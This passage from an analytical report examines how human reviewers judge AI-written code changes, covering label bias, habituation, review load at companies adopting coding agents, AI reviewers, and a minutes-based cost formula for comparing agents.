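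Reviewers may also have missed the label. Butler and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had noticed it, but the written responses provide indirect evidence. AI came up in 28 of 238 responses about code with the label and in 7 of 236 about code without it. If only half of the reviewers noticed the label, the results would still be consistent with a penalty of 0.26 standard deviations among those who did.

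A study can also find no supported effect when a moderate one exists. Suppose half of Singh's 385 participants saw an incorrect revision, split equally between the two labels, or about 96 people per label. If around half of them accepted the revision, the 95% interval for the difference between labels would be about ±14 percentage points. A label that raised or lowered acceptance of faulty code by ten points could easily go undetected.

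The studies also differed in who reviewers were told had written the code. Butler's label described a person who had used AI as a tool and remained responsible for the result, while Huang's experiment presented a coding agent that opened its own pull request. Reviewers may react differently to the two, so an evaluator should test the label that reviewers will see in practice.

Even if reviewers clearly judged code differently because of its label, they would not always be wrong to do so. In these experiments the code is the same under both labels, so the label gives no information about its quality, but at work it often does. If 20% of an agent's changes are faulty but only 5% of a colleague's, reviewers should need less evidence of a fault to reject the agent's changes. They rely on the label too much if they reject changes that their own checks have shown to be sound.

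Butler's result for rank suggests that an agent used by senior engineers could earn better reviews for the same code, because people often submit an agent's code under their own names. An evaluator comparing agents should either hide the submitter's name and rank or assign them at random. Asking reviewers whether the name influenced them is unlikely to help. In an eye-tracking study that Butler and colleagues cite, every participant looked at the profile picture on a pull request, but only 2% reported doing so.

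### Comments, polish and complex code

Reviewers also respond to how code looks. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) tested whether comments in AI-written JavaScript affect how much of the code people use. They gave 173 programmers AI solutions with or without AI-written comments, then compared each person's submitted code with the AI's version. The comments significantly affected how much of the AI's code programmers used, whatever their expertise.

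Code similarity is a better measure of reliance than asking people how much AI code they used, since they may not remember, but it doesn't show whether the reliance was justified. Comments could help a programmer recognise a good solution, or make any solution look finished. An experiment could distinguish these effects by adding the same kind of comments to sound and faulty code. If people adopted more of both, the comments would only have made them less strict, as some explanations do.

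Practitioners complain about code that looks right but isn't. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes a 2026 analysis by Baltes, Cheong and Treude of 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about low-quality AI output. Difficulty of review was one of its three main themes. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 158 people said AI-written changes were harder to approve than human ones, and 46 of them described code that seemed convincing but hid errors. These complaints can't show how often code that looks right misleads reviewers, because the posts were all about bad output and the survey asked what makes AI-written changes harder to approve.

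The evidence on complexity is stronger, because Singh and colleagues measured people's decisions on revisions whose correctness the researchers knew. They predicted that people would be more likely to accept a ready-made suggestion when code is complex, because complex code takes more mental effort and leaves them less certain.

Complexity mainly makes reviewers less strict if they accept more correct revisions of complex code as well as more incorrect ones, but it makes them worse at telling the two apart if they accept only more incorrect ones. Telling reviewers to be stricter would help in the first case but would lead them to reject correct changes in the second. In long-running projects, agents' code tends to become more tangled as they extend it, so a reviewer could miss more faults in the tenth change than in the first even if the agent made no more mistakes.

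Experience does not fully protect reviewers from misplaced trust. Comments affected expert programmers in Li's study, and senior and junior reviewers in Butler's study did not differ significantly in their preference for senior authors. Expertise may still make a difference, because an experiment needs many more participants to compare groups of reviewers than to detect an average effect.

In a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The assistant is now outdated and the participants were writing code, not reviewing it, so the result is mainly useful as a historical example of why confidence is a poor measure of quality.

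### What reviewers say they require

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they review human-written and AI-written changes. Of these, 78.2% said they had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. 64.9% rated their initial trust in the code's correctness lower for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, 24.3% rated it the same and 10.9% rated it higher. In a separate question, 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes.

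| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks approval while a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves and records the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Pauses review because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

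Respondents named about as many ways of verifying difficult logic in AI-written changes as in human-written ones (an average of 2.90, against 3.03), but they favored different ones. More of them run or inspect the tests for AI-written changes (65.0%, against 52.1% for human-written ones), and more rewrite part of the logic themselves (20.5%, against 11.1%). For human-written changes, 52.6% said they sometimes trust the author's reasoning, while only 15.0% said they trust AI output because its tests pass.

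Each respondent answered the survey's questions about both human-written and AI-written changes, which makes these comparisons more reliable than surveying two separate groups. With separate groups, a few extra strict people in the AI group could look like an effect of AI. Here, someone who is strict about everything gives the same answer twice and does not affect the comparison. When asked what they would do about a remaining doubt, 41.4% of respondents were stricter with AI-written changes, 11.7% were less strict, and 46.8% were equally strict, excluding answers that could not be ranked.

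Pairing still leaves some problems. Both versions of each question appeared on the same page, always with the one about human-written code first, and the introduction announced the comparison, so respondents could guess which differences the researchers expected. They may also have imagined different kinds of change for the two versions, such as a colleague's small fix and a stranger's large AI-written rewrite. It would then be reasonable to be stricter with the rewrite, whoever had written it.

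More fundamentally, the survey records what people say they typically do, and it does not include any code. A respondent who claims to block every doubtful AI-written change might approve one when busy. Even if the answers are accurate, nobody knows whether the blocked changes were faulty, so the 43.9% who block could be catching faults that others miss or rejecting a lot of sound code. Rahman and colleagues warn against treating the answers as observed behaviour or the differences as effects of AI authorship alone.

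The survey's companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, is about which changes reviewers consider worth their time. Respondents did not consider AI authorship in itself a reason to reject a change. They were more willing to review a change if it was limited in scope, fitted the project, came with checks beyond the automated ones, and had a responsive human who would maintain it after the merge. The paper uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when a change lacks these qualities. A contributor can generate a change in minutes, but a reviewer then has to work out why it exists and whether anyone has tested it.

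The paper also cites evidence that newcomers may bear part of the burden. Afroz and colleagues analyzed 294 repositories and found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% below the estimate of what it would otherwise have been. Overwhelmed maintainers could be rejecting sound work from strangers, which would be under-reliance, or the strangers' changes may have become worse. A panel could distinguish between these explanations by judging a sample of the rejected changes.

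### How trust changes with experience

Shah and colleagues measured students' attitudes over a short period and found that they came to trust Copilot more. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at what reviewers did over seven months. It covered 400 people in the AIDev collection who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half.

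Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most reviews contain only comments, so these percentages don't add up to 100%. The average number of comments on specific lines also fell, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for the rest.

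Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, where people stop looking carefully after many uneventful reviews. They rule out some alternatives. The typical size of agents' pull requests did not fall, and reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. In the same repositories, approval of human-written changes declined between January and June 2025 while approval of agent-written changes rose. By June, reviewers approved agents' changes about ten percentage points more often than people's. If habituation is the cause, the strictness that people describe in surveys may not last, or may not show up in their decisions.

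The main weakness, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not measure code quality. All the main agents received updates during the period, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. But comment counts don't measure how thoroughly people read, and the strong correlation they report between rising approval and falling comments (−0.56) is roughly what we would expect whether or not that trust was well founded.

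They also argue that the change comes from each reviewer's experience, not the passage of time, because experience predicted approval better in their model. But the two rise together for any one person, so they are hard to separate. Experience could also have improved the code, since someone who has worked with an agent for months may have learned which tasks to give it and how to describe them. Their later approvals would then reflect better code, even if the agent had stayed the same.

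Review latency adds little evidence either way. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues infer that pull requests waited longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time reading them, but they did not measure reading time. Seeding faults of equal difficulty into each person's early and late reviews would test for habituation directly, because better agents could not explain a drop in the share of seeded faults caught.

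In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, people who had reviewed more AI-written changes tended to report a smaller difference in trust between human and AI authors, but the correlation was weak (−0.13). The survey compared different people at a single point in time, so it can't show that anyone's trust grew. People who distrust agents may just review fewer of their changes.

### Remedies and their costs

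A remedy can improve reviewers' discrimination or only make them stricter. Suppose a warning about AI-written code makes a team of reviewers like A as strict as B. Over the same 200 changes, they catch eight more faults but also reject 16 more sound changes, so the warning has only made them stricter. If they instead learned to trace what each change affects, they might catch the same eight extra faults without rejecting any more sound changes, which would be an improvement in discrimination.

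**Required checks.** A project could require reviewers to run the changed code before approving it. The closest evidence is Tang's experiment, in which people who knew that an AI had written the code checked more and repaired it better, but had a higher workload. The better repairs don't show whether people had become better at telling good code from bad or only more suspicious. None of the experiments described here tested a required check on AI-written changes. If each check took five minutes, checking 200 changes would add nearly 17 hours. If the checks caught eight more faults, that would be about two hours per fault. The check also has to suit the risk. Tom could have run the billing program on a customer with no postcode, seen it work, and still missed the mistyped postcodes.

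Encouraging reviewers to try harder may not improve their reviews. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 183 students each completed five reviews, some in a tool with game-like features. The features had no effect on the quality of the reviews.

**Showing what a change affects.** The same paper describes a more promising experiment by Hanam and colleagues on change impact analysis, which identifies the other parts of a program that a change can affect. Tom lacked this information about the address function. With this analysis, participants found more bugs and finished sooner. This looks like better discrimination, since the tool gives reviewers information about the code, but confirming that requires knowing how many false alarms they raised. The experiment also had only 11 participants.

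In the survey, 57.7% of respondents said that the size of an AI-written change affects their initial trust, compared with 45.0% for a human-written one. Reviewers' preference for small changes doesn't mean they catch more faults in them. Splitting a change also takes time and can hide a fault that arises only when the parts work together. A fair test would put the same faults into a whole change and a split version, give each version to different reviewers, and count the total review time across all the parts. Singh's result suggests treating complexity separately from size, because a short change to intricate code may still be hard to judge.

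**Highlighting uncertainty.** A tool can mark the lines where the AI was least certain, so that reviewers look there first. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a study of this idea whose title includes the phrase "generation probabilities are not enough". A generation probability measures how predictable the text was to the model, not whether the code does what the project needs. A model may assign a low probability to a variable name because another name would work equally well, yet assign a high probability to a function that rests on a wrong assumption. Highlighting could then draw reviewers' attention away from the real fault. Studies of highlighting should therefore report detection separately for highlighted and unhighlighted faults, as well as the time reviewers spend on highlighted code that has no fault.

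A team can also use risk-based review, which means spending more time on the changes most likely to do harm. According to Rahman and colleagues, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues designed such a process for AI-written changes with 17 practitioners, then surveyed 43 people about it. The survey tested whether people like the design, but not whether they catch more faults with it.

The benefit depends on how well the team can identify risky changes. Suppose reviewers have 2,200 minutes for 100 changes, 20 of which are faulty. If they spend 22 minutes on each change, they catch 60% of the faults, or 12. With the same total time, they could spend 50 minutes on each of the 20 changes rated riskiest, catching 80% of the faults there, and 15 minutes on each of the others, catching 50%. If the risky group contains 15 of the faults, they catch an average of 14.5. If the ratings are no better than chance,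 the group contains about four faults and reviewers catch an average of 11.2, fewer than if they had spent equal time on every change. A rating based on the agent's description would probably have put the billing change in the low-risk group, but a rating based on the change's edits to a shared function would not have.

Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, having a second person inspect work after a long run of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rates alongside defects found later. They did not test any of these measures. With rotation, a new reviewer has to learn the code and might miss faults that a familiar one would catch. Feedback on missed faults could help reviewers judge better, but it could also just frighten them into rejecting more code.

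Rahman and colleagues suggest experiments that compare a label alone with a package of evidence about the change, measuring detection, confidence and review time. The same design would work for the other remedies. Each group would need to judge about 80 faulty changes to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of faults caught. It would need roughly 150 if each reviewer judged ten of them and each reviewer's decisions were as strongly correlated as in the earlier example. Each group should also judge sound changes, so that the experiment measures false alarms.

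## Measuring review load in a working organisation

In experiments, reviewers get a fixed set of changes and usually enough time to judge them. At work, the number of changes depends on how much code the agents produce, and a reviewer who falls behind can approve some without reading them. Company records can show signs of this. Because the records go back years, an evaluator can compare reviewing before and after a team began using agents.

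### Preparing the records

The evaluator should first separate people from automated accounts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business software company where bots produced about 38% of the review entries and about half of all comments. Bots distort timing as well as counts. If a bot comments within seconds, every change seems to get a prompt first review, and the wait for a human reviewer looks like review time. The study therefore timed reviews from the first comment or review by a person other than the change's author.

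The study identified bots by account names and email addresses, then by behaviour, such as repeatedly posting the same template. Doubtful cases were settled by hand. One such case is a person who summons an AI reviewer by mentioning it in a comment, who is not a bot but hasn't reviewed anything either.

The next step is to identify which changes an AI wrote. The company in this study had "created-by-ai" labels on pull requests and usage logs from its AI tools. The two sources disagreed. According to the logs, 113 developers had never used AI, but 36 of them had submitted at least one labelled change. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) used finer records, from a company whose tools record the origin of each byte as it is written or generated.

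Missing labels make the review times of AI-written and human-written changes look more alike than they are. Suppose AI-written changes take 60 minutes to review and human-written ones take 40. If unlabelled changes are counted as human-written but a third of them are AI-written, their average is about 47 minutes, and the measured difference shrinks from 20 minutes to 13.

An evaluator can count as a reviewer anyone who reviewed at least one colleague's change in a given month. The average load is the number of changes divided by the number of reviewers, but a few very busy people can inflate it. He et al. found that a handful of reviewers made the average spike every March and April, so they used medians to describe a typical reviewer's work.

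Finally, the evaluator sorts changes by the human review they received. A commented review includes at least one comment written by a person, in a silent approval a person approves the change without commenting, and some changes get no human review. These categories only roughly show how much attention a change received, since a comment may be just "looks good".

### A company that set out to double its output

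In a study of one company, He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, about 90% of new pull requests carried the AI label.

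Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer handled about twice as many. The review process also changed.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A commented human review | 39% | 21% |
| A silent approval only | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

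These shares do not show that the total amount of reviewing increased, though by far less than the amount of code. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. If the shares in the table applied to those months, commented reviews rose from 39 to 65, silent approvals from 50 to about 150, and pull requests that no person reviewed from 11 to 99.

There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of commented reviews per person stayed roughly the same while the number of silent approvals per person doubled. He and colleagues found the same pattern for the median reviewer, who commented on about three changes a month throughout. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for commented reviews and to have approved most of the additional changes without comment. The records can't show how carefully they read those changes.

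He and colleagues also compared AI-labelled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the productivity target was set, AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. The researchers take this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with the AI-labelled changes. However, the 20% is a difference in elapsed time, some of which could have been spent waiting rather than reviewing.

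The company's overall merge delay is misleading because it improved only as more changes skipped review with comments. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose to 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026. Among changes that received a review with comments, it peaked near 114 hours and then stayed around 73, above its earlier level of about 63.

### Comparing developers who adopted AI at different times

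Comparing a developer's output before and after they adopt AI also picks up the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the change that would probably have happened anyway. Suppose a developer submits 10 code changes a month before adopting an agent and 14 afterwards, while colleagues without one go from 10 to 11. The estimated effect is the adopter's gain of four minus the colleagues' gain of one, or three code changes a month.

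When developers start using an agent at different times, adoption is staggered, and a company-wide event in June cannot explain a rise that begins in March for one developer and in September for another. But staggered adoption can also bias the estimate of the agent's effect. Suppose an early adopter is still improving, from 14 changes a month to 17, while a late adopter starts using an agent and goes from 10 to 12. If the analysis uses the early adopter for comparison, the agent seems to reduce the late adopter's output by one change a month (2 − 3), although it helped both. Newer methods avoid this by comparing adopters only with people who have not yet adopted.

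The estimated effect of adopting AI depends heavily on the method. In He and colleagues' basic model, adoption raised a developer's monthly pull requests by 42%. Controlling for anything that affected everyone in a given month reduced the estimate to 22%. Two of the newer methods gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

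All of these estimates assume that, without AI, adopters' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues'. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption but does not prove it. A developer might adopt an agent in the same month they join a busier project or decide to work longer hours. He et al. checked for longer hours and found that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the total gain.

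Comparing adopters with non-adopters works less well for review load, because reviewers who never use an agent still review their colleagues' agent-written code. If everyone's load doubled, the comparison would show no difference. Comparing whole teams would avoid this, provided that each team reviews only its own code. He et al. had one company-wide series for load and review coverage, so they present the doubling of load and the decline in commented reviews as trends, without claiming that AI caused them. The 20% delay is also a correlation, since developers may have used AI for changes that were harder to review for other reasons.

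### Why a flat revert rate doesn't prove that quality held up

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, often because it broke something. At this company, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Compared with other changes, AI-labelled changes were also no more likely to be followed within a week by a bug fix from the same author, rather than a new feature. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they can't rule out a less visible drop.

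The revert rate can stay the same while more faults reach the main code, because a team reverts a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault, and people who read less code may notice fewer faults. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers catch 30 of them. The team later notices half of the 20 that escaped and reverts ten. A year later, 50 of 1,000 changes are again faulty, but reviewers catch only 20, so 30 escape. If the team now notices only a third of those, it still reverts ten.

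Developers can also repair a fault without reverting the change, which gets easier when an agent can write the repair in minutes. The clerk who finds an invoice with no postcode will probably prompt a small fix to the address function, not the removal of the whole billing change. And even if the share of faulty changes stays the same, customers encounter three times as many faults when the volume of changes triples.

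In He and colleagues' comparison of individual changes, AI-labelled changes were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This means that developers seldom used the label on changes that undid earlier work. The figure doesn't show that AI-labelled changes were less likely to be undone later.

Some damage never leads to a revert, because code that is merely slow gives nobody an urgent reason to remove it. Tran and colleagues found that AI-generated C++ was reverted only about 0.9 times as often as human-written code. Over the same year, however, the compute use of functions written mostly by AI grew about 5% more than that of human-written functions, and their memory use grew about 8% more.

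A better test would take random samples of changes merged before and after the rise in AI use, and have a panel search both samples for faults without knowing the dates. Where a company traces incidents to the changes that caused them, the evaluator should follow every change for the same length of time, perhaps 90 days. Otherwise a fast-growing company will seem to improve just because many of its changes are too recent to have failed.

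### Evidence from other companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, have studied a much larger set of companies using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Their results have two versions that are easy to confuse. A Jellyfish post describes a preliminary version, with a sample of 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) describes the later version, which covers more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026.

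The figures on review come from the later version. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 days to 10.48 after companies adopted agents, which is the 49% rise mentioned earlier. TechRadar's summary wrongly gives 49% as the increase in comments, which its own article puts at 35%. Accounts also disagree about what a figure of 10.8% for AI's part in reviewing measures. Infobae describes it as the share of pull requests in which AI agents took part, and UA.News as the share for which they were responsible.

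Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences to compare companies that adopted AI at different times, as TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains. This avoids much of the problem with comparing colleagues, because companies mostly review their own code. After agents arrived, pull requests rose by 23%, comments per pull request rose by 35%, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes almost doubled, and the proportion of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%. The total number of comments would therefore be about 66% higher, or 46% higher per reviewer if the workforce stayed the same size.

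People may have written far fewer of those extra comments than the 35% increase suggests. By March 2026, AI agents were leaving about 23% of all review comments. If the increase includes those comments, and AI wrote hardly any before, then human comments per pull request rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.77 = 1.04). If the researchers excluded AI comments, human comments rose by the full 35%.

Jellyfish's post on the preliminary version is more positive, reporting that pull requests move faster and code quality does not seem to suffer. The difference could come from the tools. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, earlier work based on the same platform, Chen and Stratton looked at assistants that developers use interactively and warned that autonomous agents might have very different effects.

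Tran and colleagues, who work at Google, followed 3.52 million changes at one large technology company between April 2025 and April 2026. They compared reviews of C++ changes, about 350,000 of which were reviewable.

| Review or quality measure | AI-generated relative to human-written |
|---|---|
| Blocking threads (feedback the author must resolve before merging) | 1.92 times |
| Comments | 1.39 times |
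| Review rounds | 1.24 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Build failures | About 1.3 times |
| Reverts | About 0.9 times |

These ratios are not adjusted for the size of the change. The median AI-generated change had 89 lines and the median human-written one had 33, and larger changes should get more feedback whoever wrote them. He et al. did adjust for size and found only 9% more comments instead of 39%, though the two companies may differ in other ways.

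As with review time, adjusting for size leaves out the extra work that longer changes cause, so the unadjusted ratios measure workload better. The adjusted ratios are more useful for judging whether AI-generated code is harder to review than human-written code of the same length. If AI-generated code isn't harder to review at the same length, asking agents for smaller changes might remove much of the extra work.

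Tran and colleagues also checked whether inefficient code reached production less often when reviews were longer or had more rounds, and found no clear correlation. Reviewers may not look for inefficiencies such as needless copying of data when the code works. A company that increases review time should therefore measure which additional faults reviewers catch, because some kinds may get through however long the review takes.

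### When another AI does the reviewing

Automated review now covers most changes at the company that He and colleagues studied, but that coverage doesn't measure how much human work the reviews save. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) used a staggered difference-in-differences design to study open-source projects that adopted GitHub Copilot's AI reviewer. It estimates that adoption increased maintainers' workload by 14%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 23%.

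More submissions may explain the increase. Contributors opened many more pull requests in the first month after adoption, and pull requests from bots became larger and more numerous. A tool can shorten each review and still increase total review time. If it cut the time per change by 10% but led to 27% more changes, maintainers would spend 14% more time reviewing.

Similarly, in a survey of 2,590 people described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, those who used AI for reviewing more often did not report less difficulty with the volume of reviews. This doesn't show that AI review fails to help, because overloaded reviewers may be the first to try it, as interviews for the same study suggest. Low use can't explain the result, since 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing.

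*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 GitHub projects. In projects that adopted AI gradually or moved rapidly to agents, reviews that AI agents started, or in which several agents took part, were associated with faster decisions but not with better review quality.

People have also tended to act less on AI comments than on human ones. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), 60% of valid human comments led to code changes, while 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments did, depending on the tool. Those tools are now old, and newer ones may do much better. The share of comments that lead to changes is still a useful measure, because a comment that nobody acts on still takes time to read.

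The habits of a few prolific contributors can also look like an effect of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often a human other than the author formally reviewed changes to open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. The rate was about 80% for changes with no trace of AI, and typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written ones. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Reviewers may therefore be treating certain people's work differently, whether or not an AI wrote it. An evaluator should calculate review coverage per change and per contributor before concluding that reviewers neglect AI-written code.

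### Whether review is the bottleneck

If code takes much less work to write but people still have to review it, review could limit how much software a company delivers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a pattern consistent with this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of AI use, and matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Using all generations of AI tools together raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%.

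Their explanation is that AI output and human effort complement each other, so more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage, *X*, with human effort, *H*. If the two have equal weight, which is a simplification for this example, the stage's output is

*Y* = (½*X*^*ρ* + ½*H*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*

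The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, so *ρ* is −3. If *X* and *H* both start at 1 and *X* rises to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%.

This is stronger evidence that a human bottleneck exists than that review is the cause. The bottleneck could also be in testing, product decisions or preparing releases. Counting releases is also a problem, because a project that releases monthly will make twelve releases a year however much code goes into each. Demirer and colleagues partly address this by looking at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose but total use of them did not. Their data does not cover most software that companies write for internal use.

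An O'Reilly article argues that the real constraints were always things like product decisions, quality assurance, compliance and release processes. It cites data from CircleCI, which sells software for automated testing and deployment, showing intense activity on work in progress but flat or falling activity on the main code. But it also quotes an engineering director for Claude Code who says that review, verification and security have replaced coding as her team's bottlenecks.

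Faster review speeds up delivery least where approved changes wait in batches for release. Suppose a company releases its software every 28 days, and reviews take three days. If changes arrive evenly, cutting reviews to one day lets about one change in 14 catch an earlier release. The other 13 reach users on the same day as before. Hiring more reviewers to speed up delivery would then be mostly a waste, although the hours reviewers spend would still be worth measuring.

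The existing studies don't show which case is more common. The company that He and colleagues studied merged far more changes, partly by sending fewer of them through human review, but the researchers had no release records to show how many reached users. Chen and Stratton found longer reviews and no significant increase in completed features. But if most of the additional pull requests were merged, slow review can't be the only reason they didn't lead to more features.

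Surveys and usage figures from vendors are weaker evidence. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work. In those figures, teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests and had 91% longer review times, but such teams may have been busier or growing faster to begin with. In a GitLab survey reported in IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, 85% of 1,528 respondents said AI had shifted the bottleneck to reviewing and validating code. GitLab sells tools for those stages. Its report also names compliance, security scanning and deployment as places where work gets stuck, which supports the opposing side. Chen and Stratton also rely on a vendor's data, but they are outside researchers who compared companies over time.

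To test whether review is the bottleneck in one organisation, an evaluator needs five timestamps for each change: submission, first human review, approval, merge and release to users. A queue that keeps growing before approval, while approved changes go out promptly, suggests that review is the bottleneck. Long waits after approval suggest that it is a later stage. The evaluator should also link each change to its feature, since a single change waiting for a design decision may hold up a feature that needs ten.

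An experiment would be more convincing. The company could give randomly chosen teams extra reviewing time for two or three months, then compare how many features each team delivers. If review is the constraint, the teams with extra time should deliver more. If they only accumulate more approved changes, the constraint is somewhere else.

### A short set of numbers to monitor

Most organisations can't run a full study every month, but they can track a few numbers that are hard to game all at once.

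| Number to track | How people can game it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per human reviewer | Add reviewers who approve only a few changes each | Share of reviews done by the busiest tenth |
| Share of merged changes with a human comment | Write "looks good" or paste in an AI's comment | Read a random sample of comments |
| Active review minutes per change | Leave the page open, or report fewer minutes | Compare with a few recorded reviews |
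| Time from request to decision | Approve unread, or close a slow request and open a new one | Separate commented reviews from silent approvals, and link reopened requests |
| Share of seeded faults caught | Warn colleagues, or plant obvious faults | Change who plants them, and compare them with real faults |
| Faults found within 90 days per 100 merged changes | Repair faults quietly, or record repairs as new features | Have a panel search a sample of merged changes |

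The evaluator should report these numbers separately for AI-written and human-written changes. They should be reported by team rather than by individual reviewer, so that reviewers have less reason to distort them. The evaluator should also report the median size of a change alongside the per-change numbers, because if an agent starts submitting changes twice as long, the load per reviewer will look lighter than it is.

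People are most likely to game a number once it becomes a target. At the company that He and colleagues studied, engineers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the researchers found that the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. Approving changes without reading them would also have helped, but pull request size doesn't show whether engineers did this.

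## Combining the measures to compare agents

One agent's changes may be quick to review but contain more faults that reviewers miss, while another agent may write better code but interrupt people often. To compare them, an evaluator has to express review, rework, interruptions and missed faults in one unit. Minutes of human time are a natural choice because evaluators already measure the first three that way.

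### Expected human cost per finished task

For an average task, the expected cost in minutes is

cost = *R* + *p* × *W* + *n* × *I* + *e* × *L*

| Term | Meaning | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | Active review minutes, over all reviewers and rounds | Reviewers' reports, corrected with a sample of recordings |
| *p* | Share of the agent's changes that reviewers reject | Verdicts of a maintainer panel or the team's own reviewers |
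| *W* | Rework minutes per rejected change | Timed repairs |
| *n* | Interruptions per finished task | Log of the agent's requests |
| *I* | Minutes per interruption, including resumption lag | The same log |
| *e* | Chance that a finished task leaves an escaped fault | Share of changes that are faulty × share of faults that reviewers miss |
| *L* | Minutes that an escaped fault costs | Incident records, or an agreed estimate |

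A task is finished when a change that seems to resolve it reaches the main code, whether that change is the agent's first version, a repaired version or a person's replacement. Minutes spent on abandoned tasks still count, so the evaluator divides the total minutes by the number of finished tasks. Time spent rereading a repaired change counts toward *R* and not *W*, so that it isn't counted twice.

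The pass rate and the quality of the agent's explanations have no terms of their own, but they affect the total cost through the other terms. For example, a misleading description can shorten *R* and raise *e*. Reviewers' mistakes also affect the total, since rejecting a sound change raises *p*. The total therefore describes an agent together with its reviewers, so a fair comparison of two agents requires the same reviewers.

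### A worked comparison

Suppose agent A passes 80% of its tests and agent B passes 72%. A team tries both on similar tasks and has people do some of the tasks by hand. An escaped fault takes an average of 300 minutes to deal with.

| Minutes per finished task | Agent A | Agent B | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | – | – | 60 |
| Review | 30 | 18 | 10 |
| Rework | 50% × 45 = 22.5 | 45% × 40 = 18 | – |
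| Interruptions | 2 × 6 = 12 | 1 × 6 = 6 | – |
| Escaped faults | 6% × 300 = 18 | 4% × 300 = 12 | 2% × 300 = 6 |
| Total | 82.5 | 54 | 76 |

Agent A has the higher pass rate but costs 28.5 minutes more per task than B, and 6.5 minutes more than doing the work by hand. (Rework on hand-written code is part of the 60 minutes of writing.)

The cost of an escaped fault is usually the least certain number, so the evaluator should calculate the value at which the ranking would change. If a fault costs *L* minutes, agent A costs 64.5 + 0.06*L* and hand work costs 70 + 0.02*L*, so A is cheaper only if *L* is under 137.5 minutes. B is cheaper than hand work if *L* is under 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours. A team that is unsure whether a fault costs two hours or ten can still choose B over hand work, but it can't decide between A and hand work.

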